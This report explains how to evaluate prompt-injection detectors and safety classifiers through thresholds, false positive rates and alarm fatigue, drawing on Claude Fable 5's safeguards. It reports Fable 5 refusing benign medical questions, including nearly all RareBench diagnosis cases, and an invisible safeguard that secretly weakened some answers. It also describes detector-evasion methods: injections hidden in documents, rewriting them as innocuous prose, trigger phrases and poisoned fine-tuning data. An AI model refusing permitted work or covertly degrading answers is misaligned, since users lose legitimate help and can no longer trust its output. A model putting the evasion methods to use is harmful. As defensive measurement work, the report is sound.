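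AUROC also ignores the base rate, because it treats hostile and benign inputs separately. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) plots the same scores in two ways for an artificial dataset with a class ratio of 1 to 100. The ROC curve looks excellent, but the curve of precision against TPR shows that the detector would be impractical for many uses. Precision changes with the base rate, so a tester whose real traffic has a smaller share of attacks than the test set should recalculate that curve with Bayes' rule.

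### Detection at a fixed false positive rate

The usual alternative to AUROC is to choose an FPR the owner could accept and report the TPR at that point. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) does this for prompt-injection detectors. Its benchmark combines benign chatbot questions with requests from applications that add outside text to a prompt, and some of these requests carry injections. The researchers trained their own detectors on one part of the benchmark and tested them, along with existing detectors, on about 24,000 inputs from other datasets.

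| Detector | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR | TPR at 0.05% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptShield, 8 billion parameters | 0.998 | 94.8% | 65.3% | 47.5% |
| PromptShield, 184 million parameters | 0.976 | 43.2% | 31.5% | 0.0% |
| PromptGuard | 0.874 | 12.8% | 9.4% | 1.5% |
| InjecGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| Fmops | 0.754 | 13.0% | 2.1% | 1.5% |

The two PromptShield detectors differ by only 0.022 in AUROC, but the larger one catches more than twice as many attacks at 1% FPR. PromptGuard has a much higher AUROC than InjecGuard but catches fewer attacks at 1% FPR. Their ranking also depends on the FPR chosen, since PromptGuard catches more attacks than InjecGuard at 0.1% but fewer at 0.05%.

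PromptShield's lead is probably larger here than it would be elsewhere. Many of the injections in its training and test data follow the same four strategies, although the wording and the surrounding documents differ. Jacob and colleagues also left out attacks that use optimisation to search for effective wording.

The figures for the larger PromptShield detector show the drawback of a strict threshold. The results below assume that the same rates hold for the 1,000,000 daily inputs in the earlier example.

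| FPR | Attacks caught, of 100 | Attacks missed | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 5 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.5% | 88 | 12 | 5,000 | 1.7% |
| 0.1% | 65 | 35 | 999.9 | 6.1% |
| 0.05% | 48 | 52 | 500 | 8.7% |

Moving from the first row to the last makes an alarm nine times as likely to be true but results in ten times as many misses. An AUROC of 0.998 does not show that the owner would face this tradeoff.

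*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) reports similar reversals when detectors were compared on prompts unlike their training data. One test set combined 384 harmful prompts with 384 ordinary instructions. The table gives averages over three training runs for four of the paper's models. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the hostile and benign classes.

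| Detector | AUROC | Macro-F1 | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, a small language model, plus a rule-based score | 0.867 | 0.750 | 45.6% |
| DeBERTa, another small language model | 0.854 | 0.753 | 33.7% |
| Model of meaning that passes uncertain prompts to another model | 0.784 | 0.716 | 0.0% |
| Model of word frequencies | 0.673 | 0.496 | 11.1% |

DeBERTa has the best macro-F1 by a slight margin, but at a 1% false positive rate (FPR) its detection rate is 12 percentage points lower than the RoBERTa combination's. The third model easily beats the word-frequency model on both summary scores but detects no attacks at 1% FPR, because a few harmless prompts score at least as high as every attack.

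The choice of benign inputs also affected the results when Akinrele and Gowda tested an outside product built on the ProtectAI v2 detector. When the benign prompts contained words typical of attacks, the product detected no attacks at 1% FPR and 0.3% of them at 5% FPR. On a more conventional set of injections and harmless prompts, it detected more attacks at both FPRs than the selected models they compared it with.

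### From reviewing capacity to a threshold

An owner can calculate a tolerable FPR before testing any detector. Suppose that people review every alarm, and that five of them work eight hours a day at Erbacher's rate of 12 alerts an hour. They can handle 480 alarms. To be safe, the owner should reserve time for all the hostile inputs expected in a day, since a good detector may catch nearly all of them:

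tolerable FPR = (alarms the team can review − hostile inputs expected) / benign inputs.

If 100 of 1,000,000 inputs are hostile, the maximum false positive rate is 380 / 999,900, or 0.038%. If the detector blocks inputs automatically, the limit on false positives is the number of benign inputs the owner is willing to block in a day, with no deduction for reviewing time.

The tester next runs the detector on benign inputs that are not used in its training or the final test. With 100,000 inputs, a target FPR of 0.038% allows 38 false alarms, so the tester sets the threshold at the 39th highest score and flags only inputs that score above it. A set of 1,000 would be too small, because a single false alarm would already give an FPR of 0.1%.

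The alarm threshold needs to be set even when a detector comes with a default. At its default threshold of 0.5, PromptGuard flagged 2.9% of the benign inputs in the PromptShield benchmark and caught 22.8% of the attacks. Jacob and colleagues had to raise the threshold to 0.99988 to bring the false positive rate down to about 1%, and this cut the detection rate to 12.8%. Meta, which developed PromptGuard, had reported a detection rate of 71% at a 1% false positive rate on different data.

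Some detectors have no usable threshold at a very low FPR. If too many benign inputs share the maximum score, the tester can only flag all of them or none. This is why the smaller PromptShield detector has 0.0% in the first table. It may still have given some attacks high scores.

The threshold should then stay fixed while the tester takes three measurements:

- the FPR on new benign inputs, to see whether the detector keeps within its limit
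- the TPR on ordinary hostile inputs
- the TPR on hostile inputs that an attacker has altered to score below the threshold.

By Kerckhoffs' principle, the attacker in the third test should know the threshold. A tester who lowers the threshold after testing has to start again with fresh data. If the first measurement gives a false positive rate of 0.08%, the team will get about 800 false alarms a day, far more than it can handle, even if both detection rates are high.

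Researchers often publish results without separating the data used to set a threshold from the data used to test it. Arp and colleagues list this among the common pitfalls of machine learning in security. If the tester chooses the threshold on the benign test inputs themselves, the FPR on those inputs matches the target by construction and no longer tests the threshold. The TPR is then the one an owner would get with a perfectly placed threshold.

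Jacob and colleagues chose their thresholds on the data they used for evaluation, and write that they should have used separate validation data. Liu did the same for the tool outputs and notes that it favours the detectors. Akinrele and Gowda chose the threshold with the best macro-F1 for each model on validation data, then froze it. However, they took their detection rates at 1% FPR from each test set's own ROC curve. They could not have set a threshold for 1% FPR on the validation set, because it had only 41 benign prompts and one false alarm would have meant an FPR of 2.4%.

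If the TPR at the tolerable FPR is too low, the owner can change what happens after an alarm. In a survey that Erbacher cites, security executives at large companies said that 64% of their alerts were redundant, so merging duplicates would free much of the reviewers' time. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies, because acting on every alarm is costly when few users are attackers.

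One simple way to wait is to respond only when two inputs from the same user both raise alarms. With a TPR of 80%, an FPR of 1% and independent errors, two inputs from an attacker both raise alarms 64% of the time, and two from an innocent user do so 0.01% of the time. Errors are rarely independent, though, because someone whose ordinary work resembles an attack will set off the detector repeatedly. An attacker who needs only one input may also finish before the second alarm.

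### When the attacks change and the threshold stays

In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested how well a fixed threshold works for four detectors: ProtectAI v2, two sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard 2, and Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose language model asked to judge whether each input was an injection. Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of a set of harmless prompts, then applied the same threshold to other kinds of input.

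The original attacks were direct, meaning the whole prompt was the attack. In the "hijack" test, an email or a table contained an instruction to change the answer's form, for example to emoji or a cipher. The third test used jailbreaks, and the fourth used harmless prompts with words that often appear in attacks. Each cell gives the share of attacks missed, then the FPR.

| Detector | Direct attacks | Hijacks in documents | Jailbreaks | Harmless prompts with trigger words |
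|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 54.8% / 1.0% | 69.3% / 39.7% | 13.6% / 1.3% | no attacks / 46.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 53.2% / 1.0% | 69.3% / 14.5% | 1.0% / 16.6% | no attacks / 19.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller | 83.7% / 1.0% | 96.7% / 2.7% | 8.3% / 19.6% | no attacks / 13.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 31.2% / 1.0% | 80.5% / 0.1% | 8.1% / 8.8% | no attacks / 2.9% |

The false positive rate changed as much as the miss rate. At a threshold where ProtectAI v2 flagged 1% of harmless prompts, it flagged 40% of harmless documents. It caught only 31% of the hijacks, so it was more likely to flag a harmless document than a hostile one. Changing the threshold cannot improve its AUROC on this test, which was 0.42, worse than guessing.

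One reason is that harmless text around an attack can lower the attack's score. ProtectAI v2 gave hijack instructions an average score of 0.52 on their own and 0.07 inside a document. Extra length did not cause the drop, since the average was 0.60 with 600 characters of meaningless padding and 0.007 with 600 characters of a coherent document.

Biswas worries most that an application may treat a low score as proof of safety. The study measures this risk with "severity", the average of one minus the score over all missed attacks. Severity was between 0.99 and 1.00 in every test with enough misses to calculate it, and Biswas concludes that these detectors are almost fully confident when they are wrong.

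For the three dedicated detectors, however, the constant severity follows mostly from their thresholds of 0.028, 0.004 and 0.021. A missed attack must score below the threshold, so severity could not have fallen below about 0.97. The constant severity is therefore weak evidence about how the detectors respond to new attacks.

The average score over all attacks, caught or missed, is more useful. For the larger Prompt Guard 2, it was about 0.23 on direct attacks and 0.003 on hijacks. Every input in the hijack set was an attack, but an average of 0.003, read as a probability, would mean that only about 3 in every 1,000 were.

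Expected calibration error, a common check on whether scores work as probabilities, can miss this problem. It groups inputs by score and compares each group's average score with the share of its inputs that are attacks. On scams and misinformation planted in documents, the larger Prompt Guard 2 model had an error of only 0.062. But 60 of the 838 inputs were attacks, so a detector that scored every input as zero would have had an error of just 0.072. Over the attacks alone, the model's error was 0.907.

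A badly calibrated detector can still separate attacks from benign inputs, as long as its owner sets the threshold from data and doesn't read the scores as probabilities. With its threshold of 0.004, the same detector caught 78% of those planted scams and misinformation, although its FPR was 14.5%.

The Qwen judge had an AUROC of 0.909 on hijacks but missed 80.5% of them. Biswas attributes the misses entirely to the frozen threshold, which had become too strict for documents and flagged only 0.1% of the harmless ones. A lower threshold would probably catch more hijacks, but it is unknown how many more it would catch at a 1% false positive rate, because an AUROC of 0.909 is compatible with either a high or a very low detection rate there.

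An owner can correct some of this drift without knowing the new attacks by setting a separate threshold for each kind of input, such as chat messages and documents. This requires only benign examples of each kind. On documents, it would lower the Qwen judge's threshold and raise ProtectAI v2's, which would remove most of ProtectAI v2's false alarms but also some of its few detections.

Biswas ran the planted instructions against two undefended language models, and just over 40% worked. The attacks that ProtectAI v2 and the larger Prompt Guard 2 missed succeeded about as often as the ones they caught, so their misses included working attacks. Biswas also had a program with no access to the detectors' inner workings rewrite injections as innocuous prose, which raised the miss rate to nearly 100%.

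### What live traffic reveals about the FPR

Once a detector is running, its owner can see how much it flags but usually not which inputs are hostile. The flag rate is the share of all traffic that raises an alarm:

flag rate = h × TPR + (1 − h) × FPR.

The flag rate equals FPR + h × (TPR − FPR), where h is the fraction of inputs that are hostile. If the detector flags hostile inputs at least as often as benign ones, the second term can't be negative, so the FPR can't exceed the flag rate. A detector that flags 1% of its traffic therefore has an FPR of at most 1% on that traffic.

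It may be much lower, and the flag rate alone can't settle the matter. All three of these situations produce a flag rate of 1%:

| Base rate | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 80% | 0.99% |
| 1% | 80% | 0.20% |
| 1% | 20% | 0.81% |

Anthropic stated that Claude Fable 5's safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions, which is a flag rate of this kind. This suggests that they triggered in at most about 5% of benign sessions on average, but the true share could be anywhere below that.

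The limit does not hold for a detector that is worse than guessing. If 10% of documents contained hijacks like those in Biswas's test, ProtectAI v2 would flag 38.8% of all documents, slightly less than its FPR of 39.7%.

The flag rate is just as ambiguous. If it doubles overnight, there may be more attacks, or users may have started sending a new kind of harmless document. If it barely changes, attackers may still have found a way past the detector, as in the first example, where the detection rate fell from 80% to 20% but the flag rate fell only from 1.008% to 1.002%.

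To measure the FPR on live traffic, the owner can have people label a random sample of the alarms. If a share r of them turn out to be false, then

FPR = flag rate × r / (1 − h).

When attacks are rare, 1 − h is so close to 1 that the owner needs only a rough estimate of the base rate. In the first example, 99.2% of the alarms are false, which gives an FPR of 1.0%.

The owner can't measure the TPR by labelling alarms, because missed attacks raise no alarm. In the same example, 20 of the 989,921 unflagged inputs are hostile, so a random sample of 1,000 unflagged inputs would have only a 2% chance of containing one. The owner has to measure detection with known attacks, either in a separate test or by sending harmless copies of them through the live system.

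## What false alarms do to users and to security

When a detector flags a harmless input, the person who sent it may get no answer, get a worse one or have to wait for a reviewer. Users who experience this often may stop trusting the system. False alarms can also help attackers, because reviewers start to skip alarms and owners switch filters off. An attacker can also trigger alarms deliberately to shut other people out. The harm from a given false positive rate depends largely on what happens after the alarm.

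### Blocked questions and weaker answers

Claude Fable 5 has separate classifiers that screen requests on subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged request goes to a less capable fallback model. Developers using the programming interface (API) get no answer to a flagged request unless they have set up a fallback themselves, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

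In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) gave the model eight sets of questions through the API and counted refusals separately from wrong answers. The table compares its results on three of the sets with those of Claude Opus 4.8, the fallback model at the time.

| Question set | Fable 5 refusals | Fable 5 accuracy, all questions | Fable 5 accuracy, answered questions only | Opus 4.8 accuracy, all questions |
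|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, medical licensing exams | 17.4% | 79.7% | 96.6% | 95.0% |
| PubMedQA, research abstracts | 20.0% | 65.0% | 81.3% | 75.2% |
| MedXpertQA, specialist exams | 12.4% | 57.7% | 66.1% | 52.7% |

Fable 5 did not correctly answer 258 MedQA questions, and 222 of these were refusals. All three comparison models correctly answered the same 215 of the 258, so most of the questions Fable 5 missed were fairly easy.

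If the 222 refused questions had gone to Opus 4.8, and it had done as well on them as on the rest, overall accuracy would have been about 96.3%, and the false alarms would have affected users very little on this test. Without a fallback, the false alarms lowered accuracy by about 17 percentage points.

Fable 5's accuracy on the questions it answered probably isn't a fair measure of what it would score without its classifiers, because the questions it refused covered a different mix of subjects. About 92% of the refused MedQA questions were on basic science, compared with 45% of the answered ones. A fair comparison would score every model on only the questions that Fable 5 answered.

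The worst results came from RareBench, which asks for a diagnosis from a list of symptoms. Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases, and the other models refused none. When Okonkwo and colleagues reworded the prompt and retried the refused cases, Fable 5 still refused 1,011. The refusal rate was 99.7% in a collection made up largely of inherited metabolic diseases and 48.8% in one made up largely of adult autoimmune diseases. The paper gives these as rates under the original wording, but Fable 5 refused all but seven cases under that wording, and the rates for the four collections imply a total of 1,011 refusals, which matches the second run.

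*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small test from June 2026, used 15 exam questions from each of eight subjects. The classifier blocked all 15 in high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes. It blocked 11 in virology, 9 in college chemistry and 8 in college medicine, but none in computer security, mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. The overall rate of 36% mostly reflects the choice of subjects, and 15 questions per subject are too few to show that the classifier generally blocks high-school biology more often than virology.

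Whether a block counts as a false alarm can depend on who defines the classifier's scope. Anthropic uses the term for blocked content outside the scope it has chosen, which includes "dual-use" biology, meaning work that could help either a drug developer or a weapon maker. A virologist whose legitimate question is blocked would therefore see a false alarm where Anthropic would count a correct detection. A published false positive rate for such a filter means little without the rule for labelling dual-use requests.

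Each block also causes smaller problems. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. The original request may then set off the classifier again if it is still in the conversation. Anthropic charges for some blocked requests even when the user gets no output, including those its biology classifier stops, to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. Innocent users pay the same charge. When an automated program runs several agents, a single blocked request can halt the whole job.

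Users' complaints show what kinds of mistake occur but not how often. A journalist at Understanding AI triggered a fallback by asking "What is protein?", though the model answered the question normally soon afterwards (*Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*). Mike Famulare, a disease modeler, reported a fallback at the start of nearly every session, even one that contained only the word "hello!". Claburn points out that a product with an estimated 18 to 30 million users will produce many complaints even if it fails only a small percentage of those users.

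### Alarms that nobody acts on

In 2013 attackers broke into the network of Target, a US retailer, and installed software to steal customers' card details. Target's new $1.6 million malware detector raised an alarm. Security staff in Bangalore passed it on to colleagues in Minneapolis, who did nothing. The detector could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had switched that feature off.

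In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) suggest that Target's Minneapolis team may have been sceptical of the alarm. They write that most security operations centres, the teams that monitor an organisation's networks, avoid automatic responses because false alarms have eroded trust in the tools. Their reading of the Target case is plausible, but one breach can't show that false alarms caused the inaction.

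The researchers surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21, from seven centres. Of the survey respondents, 14 agreed that their tools often raised false alarms and 2 disagreed, while 12 found the number of alerts from most intrusion detectors overwhelming and 4 did not. The researchers recruited through professional contacts, mostly at European security companies, so these proportions may not hold elsewhere. An earlier interview study by Kokulu and colleagues found that analysts did not consider false alarms a major problem.

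The 99% in the title is one analyst's estimate of the share of alarms that were false, so it describes precision, not the FPR. Estimates varied widely, with one survey participant saying that 1 alert in 100 was a real threat and another saying 50 in 200.

Most of these false positives were what one interviewee called benign triggers, where the detector correctly matches a pattern but the activity is legitimate. One customer sold furniture called a drop table, and every sale set off an alarm for a database attack because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data. The analysts couldn't turn the rule off, since it might catch a real attack.

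Benign triggers take up as much of a reviewer's time as any other false alarm, so they belong in the FPR. Counting them separately also helps, because they need a different remedy. A detector that misreads its input needs better training or rules, whereas one that reads its input correctly but flags legitimate activity needs information about the customer's business.

Too many false alarms can reduce the number of attacks a team finds even if its members never tire. Suppose the larger PromptShield detector from the section on thresholds screens 1,000,000 inputs a day, 100 of them hostile, and the team can review 480 alarms, which it picks at random.

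| FPR | Attacks flagged, of 100 | Alarms a day | Share of alarms reviewed | Attacks the team finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 10,094 | 4.8% | 5 |
| 0.5% | 88 | 5,088 | 9.4% | 8 |
| 0.1% | 65 | 1,065 | 45% | 29 |
| 0.05% | 48 | 548 | 88% | 42 |

The team finds the fewest attacks when it uses the setting that flags the most, because nearly all the true alarms go unread among the false ones. The team could avoid much of this loss by reviewing the highest-scoring alarms first, which has the same effect as raising the threshold.

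The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every attack they look at. If they recognise only a share a of them, then

attacks found = attacks flagged × share of alarms reviewed × a.

Alarm fatigue is a fall in attention to alarms as false alarms accumulate. One likely cause is habituation, in which people respond less and less to a repeated signal. Analysts told Alahmadi and colleagues that they also lost respect for alarms that came with no explanation, so reducing false alarms might not be enough to restore their attention.

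A tester could measure how quickly reviewers' attention falls, which interviews can't show, by planting the same harmless copies of attacks among many false alarms for one group of reviewers and among few for another, then comparing how many each group reports. The test should last days or weeks, because habituation builds up with exposure.

Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) measured how well analysts judge alarms, but not the effect of fatigue. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, they showed 12 employees of one centre real alarms from that centre and asked whether each indicated a real security problem. The analysts were correct in 83% of cases but could seldom justify their decisions correctly. The 83% figure is an overall accuracy, so it doesn't give the value of a.

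A real centre can receive far more alerts than its staff can read. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, collected 115 million network alerts from one centre over four years, or about 79,000 a day. At Erbacher's rate of 12 an hour, reading each alert would take about 820 people working eight-hour shifts. A centre with that many alerts has to filter or group most of them automatically, and nobody reviews any attack that the filter discards.

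False alarms could also weaken security by driving users to tools with fewer checks. Okonkwo and colleagues found that GPT-5 refused none of the RareBench cases that Fable 5 blocked, so alternatives exist. They didn't study whether anyone switched, and GPT-5 has safeguards of its own. An organisation that tightens a filter can check its network records for a later rise in traffic to unapproved AI services.

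### Setting off the alarm on purpose

An attacker who can make a filter block harmless requests can deny users a service. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested this kind of attack on safety classifiers and on language models trained to refuse harmful requests. They developed attacks using safe questions about programming, mathematics, reading and general knowledge, then tested whether the attacks still worked on questions they had set aside.

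They considered four kinds of attacker. Two can insert text into a user's requests, for example by tampering with a stored prompt template. One of these knows the safeguard's parameters and the other can only query it. The other two can corrupt the data used to fine-tune a model, and one of them also plants a trigger phrase that activates the refusals later.

In one test, an attacker with full knowledge of Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, used about 30 characters of innocent-looking text to make it block over 97% of user requests. In another test, 20 corrupted training examples made a ChatGPT model refuse 78% of user requests.

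These attackers need considerable access. Someone who can alter files on a user's computer could do more direct damage, such as shutting the program down. But if they trigger the filter instead, the user sees an ordinary refusal and may not suspect an attack.

An attacker may need less access to trigger false alarms in systems that read outside material. Fable 5's classifiers check everything the model reads, including search results, files and material from connected services, so text the user never typed can cause a block. An outsider who controls some of that material might be able to stop a task without touching the user's computer. This is an inference from the design, not a reported attack.

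If a service suspends accounts after several alarms, an attacker who triggers false alarms on an innocent user's account can block that user for much longer than one request. Deliberately triggered false alarms can also hide real attacks. In the table above, 500 extra false alarms a day at the strictest threshold would cut the number of attacks found from 42 to 22, even though the detector would still catch the same attacks.

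An ordinary FPR gives no warning of any of this, because it comes from inputs that nobody has altered. The tester needs a further measurement, which starts from harmless tasks and lets an attacker change only the parts an outsider could reach:

forced false alarm rate = harmless tasks that the attacker gets blocked / harmless tasks attacked.

The RedHerring attack on text classifiers is an example of the same problem outside language-model safeguards. A developer who lowers a threshold to resist evasion should repeat this measurement, because inputs that scored just below the old threshold now need a smaller change to be flagged.

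### The safety margin around Claude Fable 5

Anthropic chose to accept many false alarms when it released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. In the launch announcement, it described the safeguards as conservatively tuned and reported early data showing a fallback in under 5% of sessions, a figure that news reports then repeated. Because the company published the data on launch day, they presumably came from testing or early customers and not from the general public.

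The company also wrote there that most requests related to biology and chemistry would fall back to Opus 4.8. In August, it described the share of biology queries as "almost all."

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls the extra blocking a safety margin. For cybersecurity, the classifier blocks clearly harmful requests, ambiguous ones such as a search for security flaws that could serve either attack or defence, and a band of requests that are probably benign. Anthropic made this band larger for Fable 5 than in any earlier launch.

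One way to make the idea precise is to suppose that the classifier gives each request a score and blocks everything above a threshold t. If the lowest score of any harmful request is s, then

safety margin = s − t.

If a disguise lowers a request's score by less than the margin, the detector still catches every harmful request. The only requests the disguise can get past the detector are those that scored between t and s, which are harmless. However, every undisguised benign request in that range sets off a false alarm.

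The margin protects against a disguised attack only if the disguise lowers the attack's score by less than the margin. Placing instructions inside a document lowered their average score from ProtectAI v2 by 0.45, so its margin would have to be about that wide to cover the drop. Anthropic accepts that some bypasses will exceed the margin. The most serious kind is a universal jailbreak, which unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour.

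The margin was soon tested when researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. After the US government learned of their report, it imposed export controls on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone until 1 July.

Anthropic argues that this bypass unlocked only routine defensive work that its safeguards blocked out of caution. In the company's tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit code. These results support the claim that the bypass gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, but they don't rule out that the same technique could have unlocked something worse.

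The company nevertheless trained a new classifier, announced on 30 June, that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It said the classifier would flag more benign requests during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how many more.

The 99% detection rate applies to one known technique, so it does not measure general robustness. Users therefore faced an unmeasured rise in false alarms in return for protection against a bypass that Anthropic considered minor. The company may still have been right to make this trade, because the alternative could have been a longer suspension.

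Anthropic's main argument for the wide margin is that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed general access by weeks or months, while releasing the model sooner let people working in other fields use it in the meantime. According to the system card, Anthropic prioritized robustness and coverage over precision.

Even people who accepted that argument could find the result frustrating. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined the company. He praised the model but called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, writes that some users reported sessions stopping in the middle of a task. People working in biology and security got most of the false alarms, while early release mainly benefited everyone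 else.

Some evidence suggests that the launch safeguards were hard to break. Participants in an outside bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial. It is unknown how much of this resistance came from the margin. To find out, a tester would have to run the same attacks against the same classifier at two thresholds and report the false positive rate at each.

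### Safeguards that users couldn't see

At launch, Fable 5 also had a safeguard that acted without notifying the user. If a request appeared to concern the development of frontier language models, the system would make the answer less useful instead of passing the request to Opus 4.8. In the system card, Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Anthropic has since replaced that passage, but Willison (2026) reproduces the original.

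The effect on the organisations concerned could have been large even though the average was only 0.03%. If they made up 0.1% of customers and sent 0.1% of the traffic, about 30% of their requests would have received weakened answers. If they each sent ten times the average customer's traffic, the share would still have been about 3%.

Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, called the secret restriction "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "secret sabotage". Other critics objected that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own AI research while hindering everyone else's. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, an essay on the system card, defends the company's right to restrict such work but treats the secrecy as a serious mistake.

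False alarms are also harder to correct when users can't see them. A user who sees a refusal can rephrase the request, appeal or use another model, but one who gets a deliberately weakened answer may act on it. Outsiders can't measure the FPR of such a safeguard with any confidence, because they can't tell a weakened answer from an ordinary model mistake.

Anthropic reversed the policy within two days and apologised. Requests that this safeguard flagged would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8. The company said it had chosen invisible safeguards because it could target them more narrowly and release the model quickly with very few false positives. Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust, and making them robust takes time.

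The full statement, which frb1 reposted in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, added that visibility would mean more false positives while the company improved its classifiers. The reasoning is that when the fallback is visible, an attacker can see at once whether an attempt has failed and keep changing the wording until a request gets through. The developer then has to widen the boundary to stop requests that lie just outside it, and the wider boundary catches more harmless requests.

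The argument is sound, but secrecy would have protected the system only temporarily. Attackers could eventually have learned to recognise weakened answers by comparing them with those of other models. A tester following Kerckhoffs' principle should assume that they had. The invisible version's FPR was therefore low partly because it did not yet have to withstand people probing it. Anthropic published no FPR for either version, so the size of the increase is unknown.

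Visible fallbacks made independent testing easier, since a tester can now record which model answered each question. But The Batch's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* notes that Anthropic can retune the classifiers at any time, so a score measured with them switched on may change.

### What the fall in fallbacks leaves open

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced a more precise biology classifier. The company had rewritten the rules that separate allowed from blocked content, asked experts for comments and retrained the classifier on new data. In its testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology should now usually get through. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back, now to the newer Claude Opus 5.

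The 85% figure is the drop in total alarms, both true and false. Suppose 1,000 biology queries produced 960 fallbacks before the update and 144 afterwards, a drop of 85%. The table shows three situations consistent with these numbers, all starting from a classifier that blocked every harmful or dual-use query.

| Harmful or dual-use queries, of 1,000 | Still blocked after the update | Benign queries blocked after the update | FPR before | FPR after |
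|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 124 | 95.9% | 12.7% |
| 100 | 100 | 44 | 95.6% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 50 | 94 | 95.6% | 10.4% |

In the third case, the new classifier misses half of what it should catch, yet fallbacks fall by the same 85%. Anthropic says it verified that the classifier would still generally trigger on harmful and dual-use content. That is evidence against the third case, but Anthropic doesn't give a detection rate or say how many of the remaining fallbacks are false alarms.

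Okonkwo and colleagues ran their test before this update, so their results probably overstate how often Fable 5 now refuses medical questions. Repeating the test would show by how much, because the questions and scoring rules are fixed.

The help page, which also covers the later Fable 5.1 and 5.2, still describes the safeguards as intentionally broad and tells users to expect high fallback rates for cybersecurity work. It says that as of September 2026 false positive rates were lowest for the biology, distillation and frontier-development classifiers, but it does not give the rates. For outsiders to judge the tradeoff between false alarms and security, Anthropic would have to publish what share of benign biology queries in a labelled sample the classifier blocks, and what share of harmful ones it catches before and after an adaptive attack.

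## Scoring a classifier and its detector together

When a detector screens inputs for a classifier, their separate scores can be misleading about how well the whole system works. A detector that rejects everything has a perfect TPR but makes the system useless. A missed attack lowers the TPR but does no harm if the classifier still gives the right label.

### What a detector adds to a classifier

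An attack on the whole system succeeds only if the detector lets the altered input through and the classifier then mislabels it. *A Few Large Shifts* therefore splits the attacked inputs that the system handles safely into two groups:

share handled safely = classifier's robust accuracy + share of attacked inputs that the classifier mislabels and the detector flags.

A detector adds nothing by flagging an attack that has already failed. The classifier's robust accuracy and the detector's TPR aren't enough to work out how many flags fall on failed attacks. The share of attacks that are either flagged or classified correctly is at least the larger of those two figures and at most their sum, which is often a wide range.

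One shortcut is to assume that the detector and the classifier fail independently. The paper's results let us test this assumption on three classifiers trained against attacks, under an attack designed to defeat the defence. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the paper's figures.

| Classifier's robust accuracy | TPR | Handled safely, if independent | Handled safely, measured | Flagged, of attacks that fooled the classifier | Flagged, of attacks that didn't |
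|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.8% | 72.1% | 74.0% | 77.4% | 76% | 22% |
| 12.7% | 63.7% | 68.3% | 74.6% | 71% | 15% |
| 55.9% | 73.0% | 88.1% | 83.1% | 62% | 82% |

The shortcut was off by 3 to 6 percentage points, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. With the most robust classifier, the detector flagged 82% of the attacks that failed to fool the classifier but only 62% of those that succeeded, so its TPR overstated the share of successful attacks it caught.

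### Robust accuracy with detection

The share handled safely leaves out false alarms, so a system that rejects everything would score 100%. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, uses a stricter measure, the robust risk with detection. An input counts as safe only if it meets two conditions:

- the system accepts the unaltered input and labels it correctly
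- for every altered version within distance ε, the system either gives the correct label or rejects it.

The risk is the share of inputs that fail, and robust accuracy with detection is the share that pass. An input fails if the system rejects its unaltered version, even if the system would have stopped every attack on it. A system that rejects everything therefore scores 0%. A classifier without a detector never rejects anything, so its score is the same as its ordinary robust accuracy.

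*A Few Large Shifts* reports the share for each condition separately, using an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10 and a PGD attack with a budget of 8/255. These two shares limit the combined score to a narrow range, from their sum minus 100% up to the smaller of the two.

| FPR | Clean images accepted and labelled correctly | Attacked images labelled correctly or rejected | Robust accuracy with detection |
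|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88.70% | 99.27% | 88.0% to 88.7% |
| 10% | 84.73% | 99.68% | 84.4% to 84.7% |
| 25% | 71.71% | 99.92% | 71.6% to 71.7% |
| 50% | 48.70% | 99.95% | about 48.7% |

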